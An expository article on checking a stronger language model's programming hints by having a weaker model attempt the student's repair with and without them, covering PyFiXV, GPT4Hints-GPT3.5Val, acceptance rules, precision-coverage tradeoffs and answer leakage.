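# Using a weaker language model as a simulated learner to check a stronger model's feedback

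## Hints written by models and the problem of checking them

Validation by a simulated learner checks a language model's feedback before a student reads it. One model writes a hint, and a second, weaker model attempts the student's task several times, with and without the hint. The student receives the hint only if the weaker model does well enough with it. *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system for beginners' Python programs, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 writes the hints and the older GPT-3.5 simulates the student. The method suits programming because a computer can run the simulated learner's program to test whether it works.

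### A bug and a hint

One of their exercises asks for a program that decides whether a string is a palindrome, a word that reads the same in both directions. A student submitted something close to this:

```
def reverse(b, e, S):
    while b < e:
        S[b], S[e] = S[e], S[b]
        e = e - 1
        b = b + 1
    return S

def isPalindrome(S):
    S = list(S)
    rev = reverse(0, len(S) - 1, S)
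    if S == rev:
        return 1
    return 0
```

The function `reverse` swaps letters in the list it receives and returns that same list. `S` and `rev` therefore refer to the same object, so the comparison always succeeds and the program outputs 1 (yes) for every string, including "hq". Passing `S.copy()` to the function fixes the bug.

A hint helps the student find that fix without giving it away. GPT-4's hint here was a single sentence about how Python treats lists passed to a function, with the advice to think about this during the reversal. The student still has to work out what to change. In an earlier benchmark, reported in *Generative AI for Programming Education*, Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023) counted a hint as good only if it met all four yes-or-no criteria: it had to be correct, give information that helps with the bug, leave the student some reasoning to do, and be easy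 to read.

GPT-4 gave a wrong hint for another program, which was meant to merge two strings letter by letter but began with the wrong string whenever the first was shorter. GPT-4 told the student to look at how the program slices the longer string, which was correct. A student who trusts that hint will study a correct line and may well break it. Without the hint, they would at least have had a failing example to reason from. Beginners are badly placed to notice such a mistake because they ask for help when they are confused. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports errors in 167 of 2,389 pieces of model-written feedback on statistics exams (6.99%), even though the model had been given the correct answers. The most worrying errors were those that could give students a misconception without their noticing.

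### Terms

The *tutor model* is the language model that writes the hint or explanation. The *simulated learner* is a language model, usually weaker than the tutor, that attempts the task in place of a human student. A *judge model* assesses the hint directly, without using it to attempt the task. A *validator* is any automatic step that decides whether a hint is sent to the student, whatever kind of model it uses.

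A *test suite* is a collection of inputs, each paired with the output that a correct program should give. For the palindrome exercise, one test might pair "hq" with 0. An attempt at a programming task succeeds if it passes every test. Suites differ a lot in how many errors they catch. Those for the algorithm exercises have many cases, while the suite for an exercise on text patterns in the same study has only one.

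One attempt is weak evidence of how often a simulated learner succeeds, because language models answer partly by chance. A model builds its answer from tokens (words or parts of words), drawing each one from a list of candidates. A setting called the *temperature*, T, controls the draw. If the model gives candidate i the score zᵢ, the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). When T is near zero, the model almost always picks the top candidate, and higher values make the others more likely. Phung and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for writing hints and to 0.5 for the simulated learner, which made ten independent attempts at a time. Ten is still a small sample. A learner with a true success rate of 30% will succeed in one to five of its ten attempts about 90% of the time.

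A model is *weaker* at a task if it has a lower *unaided success*, the share of attempts that succeed without the feedback. A model's size and age are only rough guides to this. In the 2023 benchmark, GPT-4 repaired 88% of the buggy programs and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, repaired 68%, so ChatGPT was the weaker model at program repair. The gap also varies by exercise. When the models had to write the programs from scratch, GPT-4 solved all five problems, while ChatGPT solved four and repeatedly failed the fifth, which concerned Fibonacci numbers.

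*Precision* and *coverage* measure how well a validator works. Precision is the share of released hints that are good by the experts' rubric, and coverage is the share of cases in which the student gets a hint. Suppose a tutor model writes one hint for each of 100 students, and 70 of the hints are good. With no validator, coverage is 100% and precision is 70%. A validator that releases 60 hints, 57 of them good, has a precision of 95% and a coverage of 60%. It withholds 27 bad hints and 13 good ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad hint is than no hint, and on whether a human tutor can help the 40 students who didn't get one.

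### GPT-4 and human tutors in 2023

The benchmark that raised this problem was small. Phung and colleagues used five introductory Python exercises and, for each, five faulty programs based on submissions to the practice site GeeksforGeeks. The 25 programs were 4 to 31 lines long. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two experienced human tutors each wrote one hint and one explanation per program. The tutors then rated everything except their own work.

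Under the four-part rubric, 70% of GPT-4's hints were good, compared with 22% of ChatGPT's and 92% of the tutors'. Requiring the accompanying explanation to be correct as well changed the figures to 66%, 18% and 92%. The group's follow-up paper gives the rates as about 60% for GPT-4 and over 90% for the tutors. That is slightly low for GPT-4, but the difference hardly matters with 25 programs and a standard error of ten points.

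The raters found 96% of GPT-4's hints easy to understand but only 74% correct; for ChatGPT the figures were 94% and 50%. Bad hints were as easy to understand as good ones, so nobody could have screened them by style. GPT-4 had solved all five exercises itself, but working out what is wrong with someone else's attempt is a separate skill.

Phung and colleagues raised the share of good hints on the same 25 programs from 66% to 82% by adding a test that the student's program failed and a corrected version of the program to GPT-4's prompt. A validator would still need to catch the remaining 18%.

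### Figures since then

Later results are mostly better, though the studies rarely measure the same thing. In *Howzat?* (Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues, 2024), 44 Java teachers ranked hints without knowing who or what had written them. Hints from GPT-4 with a carefully built prompt ranked above those from experienced human educators. None of the writers, human or model, had seen the text of the exercise. The ranking shows which hints teachers prefer, but not how many of the hints are wrong.

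In an online data science course at the University of Michigan, experts using the four-part rubric rated 105 of 139 GPT-4 hints (76%) as good (Phung, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*). For *Comparing the hint quality of a Small Language Model*, Dekeling (2025) asked 16 lecturers and teaching assistants in Delft to assess 59 hints for exercises in Kotlin, a less common programming language. On average, 79% of them found a GPT-4o hint free of misleading content, and 60% thought it a suitable next step. For a much smaller model, with seven billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 49%.

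The most favorable result comes from *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026), in which GPT-4.1 rated 442 hints written by the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini and labeled 92.5% helpful, 5.4% vague and 2.0% incorrect. But both models come from the same company, and no expert checked the labels. Outside programming, the review *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation that found 75% of hints for logic proofs accurate.

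GPT-5 is the newest tutor model in this group of studies, and some of the courses used cheaper ones, so the best current models probably make fewer outright errors than these figures suggest. Other faults may take longer to disappear. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), people compared GPT-5 with a small model trained to tutor mathematics. When they preferred the small model, their most common reasons were that GPT-5 revealed the final answer and gave less support for the student's own reasoning, faults that better problem-solving does not obviously fix.

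### Four ways to check a hint

Researchers judge other ways of checking hints by comparing them with expert ratings. Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2026), in *ValiAssist*, watched ten people with teaching experience spend 12 minutes each working through model-written messages to programming students. Each person got through about 18 messages, or one every 40 seconds. In 58% of cases they moved back and forth between the message and the student's code, because the same message could be right for one program and wrong for another. A hint approved for one student therefore has to be checked again before it goes to the next.

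Forty seconds per check is manageable. In Heickal and Lan's course, 1,021 submissions fell under the written-hint condition, and one person could have checked that many in eleven or twelve hours over the term. Delay is a harder problem. In *Closing the Loop* (Phung, Brooks and colleagues, 2025), which studied another run of the Michigan course, students who found a GPT-4o hint unhelpful could pass the question on to an instructor. The model's hints arrived in about 20 seconds. The instructor's replies took 17.8 minutes to write and arrived after 13.5 hours on average, mostly because the instructor was offline when the question came in.

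Experts also make mistakes. About half of the instructor's replies were incorrect or insufficient, though there were only 16 questions, all ones where the model's hint had already disappointed. Experts and students can also disagree about what counts as help. In the study of 139 hints, they disagreed on 48 (34.5%), and in 37 of those cases the experts approved of a hint that the student had found useless. Often the student wanted more detail or was stuck on something that wasn't apparent from the code alone.

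A judge model removes the delay because it needs only a few seconds of computing. *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a paper on judge models' tendency to be too agreeable, gives typical instructions: find the mistakes in the student's program, compare them with the proposed fix, then assess the feedback. But the judge has to diagnose the bug itself, and it may miss the same errors as the tutor model or favor the same kind of feedback. In the mathematics study, GPT-5, acting as judge, mostly ranked its own tutoring above the small model's, while a different automatic evaluator more often ranked them the other way round. GPT-5's rankings agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.44, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two human raters in the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 study reached 0.65.

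Trials with real students come closest to measuring what matters, but they are slow. Heickal and Lan needed ethics approval, a semester and a course of 365 students, and their data covered 215 of those students across 17 lab sessions. The odds of eventually solving a problem were about 2.3 times as high for students with written hints as for those with no AI feedback. Because hints appeared only after a failed attempt, Heickal and Lan treat this as an association and claim no causal effect. Trials can also measure learning beyond the current exercise. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes one in British classrooms that followed students into the next unit to see whether they could solve a new problem unassisted. Such tests are rare. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring by language models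 and found that ten measured human learning directly and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Trials can't screen individual hints, because the student has already read the hint by the time the result is in.

The remaining option is a trial on a simulated learner. It takes about twenty attempts by a cheap model, ten with the help and ten without, plus the time to run the tests. No person has to wait or be misled. The trial needs a task with an automatic test of success, which rules out most essays, and it measures how the help affects a model rather than a person.

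Simulated students predate language models. In a 1994 paper, *Applications of Simulated Students*, Kurt VanLehn, Stellan Ohlsson and Rod Nason described three uses for them: teachers could practise on them, students could learn alongside them, and lesson designers could try out material on them before using it in class. Checking hints is an example of the third use. The early simulated students were sets of explicit rules. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) traces their development from early-1980s models that represented arithmetic mistakes as faulty procedures to SimStudent, a 2007 system that learned its rules from interaction. When such a program made a mistake, a researcher could find the rule responsible. But each subject required a lot of manual work, and the approach handled open-ended tasks poorly. A language model needs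 almost none of that preparation, but it contains far more knowledge than a beginner has, and that knowledge cannot really be removed.

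## How a simulated learner is used to accept or reject a hint

Before pairing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the same research group tried a language model as a simulated student on a narrower class of mistakes. *Generating High-Precision Feedback for Programming Syntax Errors using Large Language Models* (Phung, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) presents PyFiXV, a system that explains syntax errors in Python programs. A syntax error, such as a missing bracket, breaks the grammar of the language, so the program can't run. These errors usually need only a small correction, and a computer can detect them without a test suite, so explanations of them are easier to check than explanations of why a program runs but gives the wrong answer.

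### PyFiXV and syntax errors

PyFiXV gives the student a corrected program and an explanation of the errors. Both come from Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on code and withdrew in March 2023. Codex-Edit, the form of the model that changes text according to an instruction, makes ten attempts to correct the student's program, and PyFiXV keeps the valid correction closest to the original. Codex-Complete, the form that continues text, writes the explanation using a prompt that includes three examples by human experts.

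Codex-Edit then acts as the simulated student. It receives the faulty program again, with the explanation as its instruction, and tries ten times to correct it. PyFiXV counts the attempts that match the corrected program, ignoring differences such as spacing and comments. If the count reaches a set threshold, the real student gets the feedback.

One student, for example, had typed a stray comma in a print statement. Codex corrected the program by deleting the comma but wrongly described the error as missing quotation marks. Adding quotation marks doesn't lead to the corrected program, and PyFiXV rejected the feedback.

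The threshold can range from one match to ten. Phung and colleagues chose it using 240 faulty programs from TigerJython, an educational programming environment, and 240 from the contest site Codeforces. Half of each collection supplied examples for the prompts, a quarter was used for calibration, and a quarter for testing. They repeated this four times so that every program was tested once. On the calibration programs, they tried all ten thresholds at three temperatures and chose the setting with the highest coverage among those with at least 70% precision. A teacher who wanted fewer errors could set a higher precision target, but fewer students would get help.

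An expert rated the feedback without knowing which method had produced it. Good feedback needed a valid correction with few changes and an explanation that was complete, correct and easy to understand. The results, in percent, were:

| Filter | TigerJython precision | TigerJython coverage | Codeforces precision | Codeforces coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 92.5 | 55.2 | 98.8 |
| Length of the explanation | 48.6 | 30.8 | 61.6 | 38.3 |
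| Simulated learner | 76.0 | 31.2 | 72.4 | 64.2 |
| Oracle at the same precision | 76.1 | 47.1 | 72.8 | 75.0 |

Coverage without a filter is below 100% because Codex-Edit sometimes found no valid correction. The length filter releases explanations shorter than a cutoff calibrated in the same way. On TigerJython it released almost the same share of feedback as the simulated learner, but less than half of what it released was good. The learner's attempts therefore carried information that length did not. Phung and colleagues had also tried filtering by the probabilities Codex assigned to its own explanation and by the explanation's similarity to the experts' examples, but both worked less well than length.

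Comparing the simulated learner with an oracle, a hypothetical filter that has access to the expert's ratings, shows how much of the lost coverage was avoidable. The oracle releases all the good feedback, then adds bad feedback until its precision falls to the simulated learner's. Its coverage on TigerJython is only 47.1%, because most of the explanations there were bad. The simulated learner withheld about a third of the good feedback on TigerJython and about 15% on Codeforces.

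The learner in PyFiXV had less information than the tutor but was not a weaker model. Codex-Edit wrote the correction and then played the student, and Codex-Complete belongs to the same family. As the student, Codex-Edit had not seen the chosen correction and had to arrive at it from the explanation. PyFiXV didn't measure how often Codex-Edit would make the same correction without an explanation. A useless explanation could pass if the bug is easy enough.

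### GPT-4 as tutor and GPT-3.5 as student

There are often many ways to fix a program that gives the wrong answer, so requiring an exact match is too strict a test for logic errors. GPT4Hints-GPT3.5Val, the system that Phung and colleagues built from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, therefore counts how many of the simulated learner's attempts pass the test suite. It also counts how many pass without the hint, as a baseline.

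The system starts by collecting information about the bug. It runs the student's program on the test suite and records the input, the program's output and the correct output for the first test that fails. GPT-4 then tries ten times to repair the program. Of the repairs that pass every test, the system keeps the one closest to the student's program. GPT-4 found at least one working repair for 92% to 100% of the programs, depending on the exercise. If it finds none, the system continues without a repair.

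GPT-4 next receives the task, the student's program, the failed test and the repair. It writes a detailed explanation of the bugs and the fixes they require, followed by a one-sentence hint about one bug. The student sees only the hint, which should be specific enough to help but still leave them something to work out.

GPT-3.5 then makes two sets of ten attempts to fix the faulty program. In one set, it receives the task and the program, with a request to make as few changes as possible. In the other, it also receives the detailed explanation. It never sees the failed test or GPT-4's repair. Testing the short hint instead of the explanation gave somewhat lower precision.

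The two prompts differ in more than the explanation. The prompt with the explanation also tells GPT-3.5 to follow it and to look for any bugs it leaves out. If anything in the explanation is wrong or too confusing, GPT-3.5 should reply that the explanation is bad and stop. That reply contains no program to test, so it doesn't count as a success. If GPT-3.5 has no successes with the explanation, it may have followed a bad explanation and failed, or it may have rejected the explanation as bad.

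If the system rejects the hint, it starts again with new repairs, a new explanation and a new hint. After three rejections it stops, and the student gets no automatic hint. Phung and colleagues suggest that a human tutor could then take over. One round takes 31 model outputs (ten repairs, one explanation with its hint, and twenty attempts by GPT-3.5), so three rounds take 93.

A new round can produce nearly the same hint, because GPT-4 writes the hint at a temperature of 0 and the wording changes little unless the repair in the prompt changes. If GPT-4 produces the same repair again, the new round mostly gives the old hint another chance to pass.

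### The acceptance rule

Let n be the number of attempts in each set (ten here), n₁ the number that succeed without the explanation, and n₂ the number that succeed with it. The system releases the hint if

n₂ ≥ n₁ and (n₂/n ≥ 0.50 or n₂/n ≥ n₁/n + 0.25).

The simulated learner must succeed at least as often with the explanation as without it. Its success rate with the explanation must also either reach 50% or exceed the unaided rate by at least 25 percentage points, which means at least three more successes in ten attempts. Without this second requirement, almost any explanation could pass when the learner succeeds at most once unaided.

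The first four cases below come from Phung and colleagues, and the other four are hypothetical:

| Case | n₁ | n₂ | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palindrome program | 2 | 6 | Release | Aided success is higher and above 50% |
| String-merging program, round 1 | 8 | 0 | Reject | The explanation lowers success |
| String-merging program, round 2 | 6 | 0 | Reject | The explanation lowers success |
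| String-merging program, round 3 | 5 | 0 | Reject | The explanation lowers success |
| Hypothetical | 0 | 2 | Reject | Below 50%, and a gain of only 20 points |
| Hypothetical | 0 | 3 | Release | A gain of 30 points |
| Hypothetical | 10 | 10 | Release | No loss, and above 50% |
| Hypothetical | 8 | 7 | Reject | One success fewer with the explanation |

GPT-4 blamed a correct line of string slicing in the merging program. GPT-3.5 often repaired that program by itself, but never with GPT-4's explanation. The unaided attempts show that the explanation did harm. Without them, GPT-3.5's failures with the explanation could mean that the program was too hard for it.

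The 25-point condition rarely changes whether a hint is accepted. It requires a gain of three successes, but five aided successes meet the 50% condition, so it matters only when the aided count is 3 or 4. The only such outcomes, written as (unaided, aided) successes, are (0,3), (0,4) and (1,4). When Phung and colleagues dropped the condition, coverage fell from 76% to 68% on the algorithm programs, a difference of two programs, and stayed the same on the other exercises.

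*Navigating the Landscape of Hint Generation Research* (2024) cites a formal definition under which a hint must raise the probability of a correct answer by more than some positive threshold ε:

P(correct with the hint) − P(correct without it) > ε.

The difference (n₂ − n₁)/n estimates the left-hand side of the definition for the simulated learner. The acceptance rule is looser than the definition because it accepts a hint when n₁ and n₂ are both 10, even though the difference is then zero.

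Chance also affects the decision. Suppose the true success rates for the palindrome program are 20% without the explanation and 60% with it, in line with the observed counts. If the attempts are independent, the hint will fail a given round about 12% of the time by chance.

An explanation that has no effect is more likely to pass when the program is easy for GPT-3.5 to repair. If GPT-3.5 repairs the program 20% of the time, the explanation passes a round about 9% of the time. If GPT-3.5 repairs it 80% of the time, the explanation passes about 61% of the time, because the number of successful repairs with the explanation only has to match or exceed the number without it. Over three independent rounds, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 24% and 94%, respectively.

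### Results on 79 programs

Phung and colleagues tested the system on 79 faulty programs. Twenty-five came from the five algorithm exercises in their earlier benchmark. The other 54 came from a data science course in an online master's program, one per student. In 24 of these, students had to correct a text pattern so that it picked out the people with a grade of B from a file. In the other 30, they had to calculate the ratio of vaccinated children who had caught chickenpox to those who had not, separately for boys and girls.

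As in the benchmark, two tutors wrote hints for every program and rated all the hints except their own by the four-part rubric (kappa 0.65). The table gives the percentage of released hints that they rated good, averaged over the two raters:

| Source of the hint | Algorithms | Text pattern | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the task and program | 66.0 | 85.4 | 78.3 |
| The same, plus a failed test | 72.0 | 85.4 | 85.0 |
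| The same, plus a repaired program | 82.0 | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| The same, plus the simulated learner | 94.7 | 97.6 | 95.5 |
| Human tutors | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| *Coverage with the simulated learner* | *76.0* | *87.5* | *73.3* |

Coverage is 100% for every method without the simulated learner.

On the algorithm programs, better prompting raised precision by 16 points without withholding any hints, which was more than half of the total improvement. The simulated learner added nearly 13 more points, but six of the 25 students would have received no hint. On the data-analysis exercise, prompting raised precision by 15 points and the simulated learner added about two more.

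The 94.7% figure means that 18 of 19 released hints were good. With so few hints, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 75% to 99%. The interval for the unfiltered 82% runs from about 63% to 92%, so the two overlap a lot. Across all three sets of exercises, the system released 62 hints, and the raters judged an average of 59.5 of them good, or 96%, with an interval of about 88% to 99%.

Phung and colleagues' significance test doesn't establish that the simulated learner improved precision, because the test combined precision with coverage. It found a statistically significant difference between the full system and each alternative (p ≤ 0.0001), but a filter that withheld a fifth of the hints at random would also differ clearly from methods that withhold none.

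The system's hints are not directly comparable with the human tutors' hints, because the tutors had to write one for every program, including those on which GPT-4 failed three times, while the system could leave those out. The tutors also rated each other's hints, and on the data-analysis programs one tutor's hints were all rated good, compared with 83% of the other's. Because each tutor's hints had only one rater, that gap may reflect a difference in the hints or in the raters. The results suggest that the hints the system released were about as good as the tutors', but not that the system could replace the tutors for the whole class.

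Without the simulated learner, the best prompt gave 70.5 good hints and 8.5 bad ones across the 79 programs (the halves come from hints the raters disagreed on). With the learner, students would have received 59.5 good hints and 2.5 bad ones, so the check removed six bad hints and eleven good ones. It did better on the algorithm programs, where it removed 3.5 bad hints and 2.5 good ones, than on the data-analysis programs, where it removed one bad hint and seven good ones.

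### Retries and unaided attempts

Much of the coverage comes from the later rounds, which added 18 students to the 44 who got a hint in the first. When Phung and colleagues allowed one round instead of three, coverage fell to 48.0% on the algorithm programs, 58.3% on the text pattern and 60.0% on data analysis. Precision was also slightly lower, at 91.7%, 96.4% and 94.4%, but each difference in precision amounts to less than one hint.

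If each round were an independent trial, three rounds would have raised coverage on the algorithm programs from 48% to about 86% (1 − 0.52³), but actual coverage was 76%. The gap was wider on data analysis, where coverage was 73% and the expected figure was 94%. Some programs evidently fail repeatedly, either because GPT-4 keeps misreading the bug or because GPT-3.5 can't fix the program even with a good explanation. More rounds would do little to help the students who wrote those programs.

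The unaided attempts account for half of the check's computation. To test whether they are necessary, Phung and colleagues tried a rule that ignored them and released any hint with an aided success rate of at least 50%. On the algorithm programs, precision dropped from 94.7% to 86.8% at the same coverage. On the text pattern, the simplified rule released a hint for all 24 students, and precision returned to 91.7%, its value with no filter. The results on data analysis did not change.

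These results fit how the rule works. GPT-3.5 can sometimes repair a program despite a misleading explanation, so six successful repairs with the explanation may look respectable, but much less so if it made nine without it. Ignoring the unaided count hides this kind of harm, especially on exercises the learner can often solve by itself.

The comparison with the unaided count matters more than the extra conditions. A rule that only required n₂ ≥ n₁ had 95.2% precision and 84.0% coverage on the algorithm programs, both slightly higher than the full rule. On the text pattern, the two rules gave the same results. On data analysis, the simpler rule accepted four more hints, about three of them good, which raised coverage from 73.3% to 86.7% and lowered precision from 95.5% to 92.3%. There is little sign in the 79 programs of the problem Phung and colleagues had worried about, that such a rule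 would accept almost any hint when the unaided count was low.

When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as the simulated learner, more hints passed and precision was lower on all three sets.

### The arithmetic of a filter

The value of a filter depends on the hints that go into it as well as on how well it separates good from bad. Let q be the share of good hints before filtering, t the share of good hints that the filter releases, and f the share of bad hints that it releases. A perfect filter has t = 1 and f = 0, and a useless one has t = f. Of all the hints written, a share qt are good and reach the student, and a share (1 − q)f are bad and reach the student. This gives

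coverage = qt + (1 − q)f

precision = qt / (qt + (1 − q)f).

The same equations can be solved for t and f when the other quantities are known:

t = precision × coverage / q

f = (1 − precision) × coverage / (1 − q).

The one-round results are the right ones to use because later rounds replace the hint. On the algorithm programs, q was 0.82, precision 0.917 and coverage 0.48. The filter therefore released 11 of about 20.5 good hints (t ≈ 0.54) and one of about 4.5 bad ones (f ≈ 0.22). Because the estimate of f rests on one released bad hint, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 60%.

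PyFiXV's larger datasets give more reliable estimates of t and f, though for an older model and a different kind of error. On TigerJython, the filter accepted about 66% of good feedback (t) and 13% of bad feedback (f). On Codeforces, it accepted about 85% and 40%. It could accept more of the bad feedback on Codeforces and still meet the target of 70% good feedback among what it accepted, because 55% of the explanations were good before filtering.

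The table shows what a filter with t = 0.54 and f = 0.22 would do for tutor models of different quality:

| Good hints before filtering | Precision after filtering | Coverage | Good hints withheld per bad hint withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 38% | 0.6 |
| 66% | 83% | 43% | 1.1 |
| 82% | 92% | 48% | 2.7 |
| 92.5% | 97% | 52% | 7.3 |

The last column helps decide whether the filter is worth using. Measured against giving no hint, the filter is worth using at q = 0.82 if a bad hint does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a good hint does good. At q = 0.925, the harm must be more than 7.3 times the benefit. The threshold rises because the filter rejects more good hints for every bad one it catches when the tutor model is better.

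In Heickal and Lan's course, 92.5% of the hints were helpful, by a more generous standard than the four-part rubric. The course also offered students test cases written by a model, and only 66% of those were valid. Filtering could therefore improve the test cases more than the hints, though checking a test case would need a separate procedure.

The table assumes that t and f stay the same as the tutor model improves, which may not be true. A better tutor probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining bad hints could be harder to catch. But retries recover some of the lost coverage, and a filter with a higher t would reject fewer good hints. Instructors who want to use the method should measure both rates on their own exercises, with enough bad hints in the sample to estimate f. If 8% of hints are bad, experts would have to rate about 600 hints to find 50 bad ones.

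### Later work by the same group

The group later used simulated learners to check programming exercises. In *Synthesizing High-Quality Programming Tasks with LLM-based Expert and Student Agents* (Nguyen, Pădurean and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote Python exercises on a chosen theme, each with a description and a test suite. Twenty simulated learners, running on the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, then tried to solve each exercise from the description alone. If fewer than half succeeded, the system rejected the exercise as unclear. This check has no unaided condition, because a learner can't attempt an exercise without its description.

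A low success rate could also come from a faulty test suite, so GPT-4o, acting as a tutor, checks the exercise separately. It writes its own solution and judges whether the exercise fits the theme and requires the intended programming concepts. The system then runs the solution on the test suite. The solution must pass every test, and the tests together must execute every line of the solution.

Nguyen and colleagues generated ten exercises for each of 25 combinations of theme and concepts, and two experts rated all 250. Among exercises whose tests agreed with GPT-4o's original solution, 53% were good. Filtering with the simulated learners alone raised this to 62%, and adding the tutor check raised it to 87%. Among exercises passed by a judge model that assessed the whole exercise directly, only 58% were good. The simulated learners raised the share of exercises with understandable descriptions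 from 85% to 99%, but they helped much less with faulty tests and not at all with exercises that missed the intended concepts.

The complete system found an acceptable exercise for 84% of the combinations, usually after rejecting most of the ten candidates. Rejection is less of a problem here than with hints, because a teacher can discard seven bad exercises and use the eighth, while a student stuck on a particular bug needs help with that bug.

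The group's classroom hint systems kept the improved prompting but did not include the simulated learner. In Phung, Choi and colleagues (2025), *Plan More, Debug Less*, 102 students in the Michigan data science course could ask GPT-4o for help with planning, debugging or improving a program. For a debugging hint, the system ran the student's code, asked GPT-4o for a repaired version and put the output and the repair into the prompt. It then sent the hint without first testing it on another model. The system worked the same way in the course run where students could pass questions on to an instructor. In that run, the checking was left to the students, who rated 146 of 673 hints (22%) as unhelpful after reading them. They rated 26% of debugging hints, the kind that GPT4Hints-GPT3.5Val was built to check, as unhelpful.

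## What the learner's success does and does not show about the hint

GPT-3.5 repaired the palindrome program twice in ten attempts by itself and six times with GPT-4's explanation, so the system released the hint. Getting from those two counts to the conclusion that the hint is good takes five assumptions:

1. The test suite separates working programs from broken ones.
2. The explanation caused the extra repairs, rather than chance or some other difference between the two prompts.
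3. The explanation helped without simply handing over the answer.
4. The hint is as good as the explanation, which the student never sees.
5. Help that works on GPT-3.5 also works on a student.

Only research with people can settle whether a hint that helps a model also helps a student. Existing experiments provide a fair amount of evidence on the other questions.

### Correct, useful and instructive

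A hint is correct if its claims about the program are true. It is useful if it makes the student more likely to fix the current bug. It is instructive if it leaves the student something to work out and prepares them for the next bug of the same kind. The simulated learner's gain (aided success minus unaided success) measures usefulness, while correctness and instructiveness have to be inferred from it.

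The palindrome case shows that a useful explanation can be slightly wrong. According to GPT-4, the function modifies the original string, and the fix is to pass a copy of that string. But Python strings can't be modified, and they have no `.copy()` method. The program had already turned the string into a list, which does have one. The hint also gives Python's "pass-by-reference behavior" as the cause, which is imprecise because the caller's list would stay the same if `reverse` assigned a new list to its own `S`. These errors made little difference to GPT-3.5's repair, which depended only on where to put the copy, but a beginner could fix the program the same way and keep the misconception.

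Experts rated the hints written for the 25 algorithm programs with the best prompt and no simulated learner. They found that 84% were correct, 82% were informative, 84% left the student some reasoning to do, and all were easy to read. Under the rubric, an incorrect hint automatically fails on information and on reasoning, so nearly all the bad hints were bad because they were incorrect. The higher precision with the simulated learner therefore came from removing incorrect hints. The check had little chance to catch hints that were correct but useless or too revealing, because the data contain almost none.

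### Answer leakage

If the tutor model sent the repaired program instead of an explanation, the learner could copy it and succeed ten times out of ten. That result would satisfy the acceptance rule however often the learner succeeded without help, and no hint could produce a larger gain. A test based on success alone therefore can't detect answer leakage, and ranking hints by gain tends to favor those that give away the most.

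Leakage covers more than the final answer. The rubric in *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of model tutors, also counts as leakage any near-equivalent of the answer and any key intermediate result that the student should have derived. For the question 2 × 12, a tutor that offers "20 + 4" has leaked. The rubric doesn't count repeating what the student has already worked out, asking a question or suggesting a direction.

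Phung and colleagues used the prompt to limit leakage, asking GPT-4 for a hint that was not too detailed. This evidently worked, but the simulated learner played no part in it. In *DebugTA*, Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured leakage separately. Their simulated learner, GPT-4o-mini, corrected faulty programs using suggestions from tutor models that had a reference solution. A final program scored zero if it closely resembled the reference and differed enough from the student's original. When a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model received the reference and everything else in a single prompt, 25% to 37% of the final programs counted as copied, depending on the dataset. With DebugTA, which breaks the tutor's work into smaller steps and renames the reference solution's variables to match the student's, 5% to 9% did.

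This measure detects copied code but misses a fix described in words. In the data-analysis exercise, one student selected children with exactly one vaccine dose instead of at least one, and GPT-4's explanation gave the full replacement condition. Applying that fix changes only one operator in the student's program, so the result would look like the student's own work.

Removing the help before the test is a more thorough remedy. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues trained student models to predict a teacher's outputs, giving them explanations during training but not during the test. Explanations available at the test can encode the answer without explaining anything. For example, highlighting the first word of a text for one answer and the second word for the other would allow a perfect score. On film reviews, a student model trained on 600 examples reached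 75.5% accuracy without explanations and 81.5% with passages marked by human experts. Without explanations, it needed 1,200 examples to reach 81.1%. But the method compares kinds of explanation over hundreds of examples, so it can't screen one hint for one student.

One way to test whether a single piece of help taught the learner a skill is to give it a new problem that needs the same skill. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reason through 1,500 problems in debugging, mathematics and brain teasers while a stronger model read along and could interrupt once. After an interruption, 25.5% of answers went from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong, a net gain of 20 percentage points. The small model then tried 300 related problems with the earlier problem and the help in its prompt, but the help did not reliably improve its answers.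 The stronger models tended to supply complete solutions, whereas people in the same role gave more targeted hints.

A hint validator could borrow this design. After reading the palindrome hint, the learner would repair a different program that also confuses a list with its copy, but without the hint. This would require a second exercise, with its own tests, for each kind of bug. The model would also be rereading an earlier conversation, which is very different from a student remembering a lesson.

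### Testing the explanation but showing the hint

In GPT4Hints-GPT3.5Val, the simulated learner gets an explanation that reveals the fix by design, while the student gets a hint that should not. In the vaccine case, GPT-4's hint was only to check the filtering conditions, especially the number of doses. GPT-3.5's success with the explanation is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-4 understood the bug than that someone could find the fix from the hint.

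Still, the hint and the explanation usually succeed or fail together. With the best prompt, the raters judged the hint good for 82% of the algorithm programs, the explanation correct for 82%, and both satisfactory for 80%. Another 2% had only a good hint, 2% had only a correct explanation, and 16% had neither. This agreement is unsurprising because GPT-4 writes the hint straight after the explanation. The two differed more often with the plainest prompt, where about one program in ten had a good hint but an incorrect explanation.

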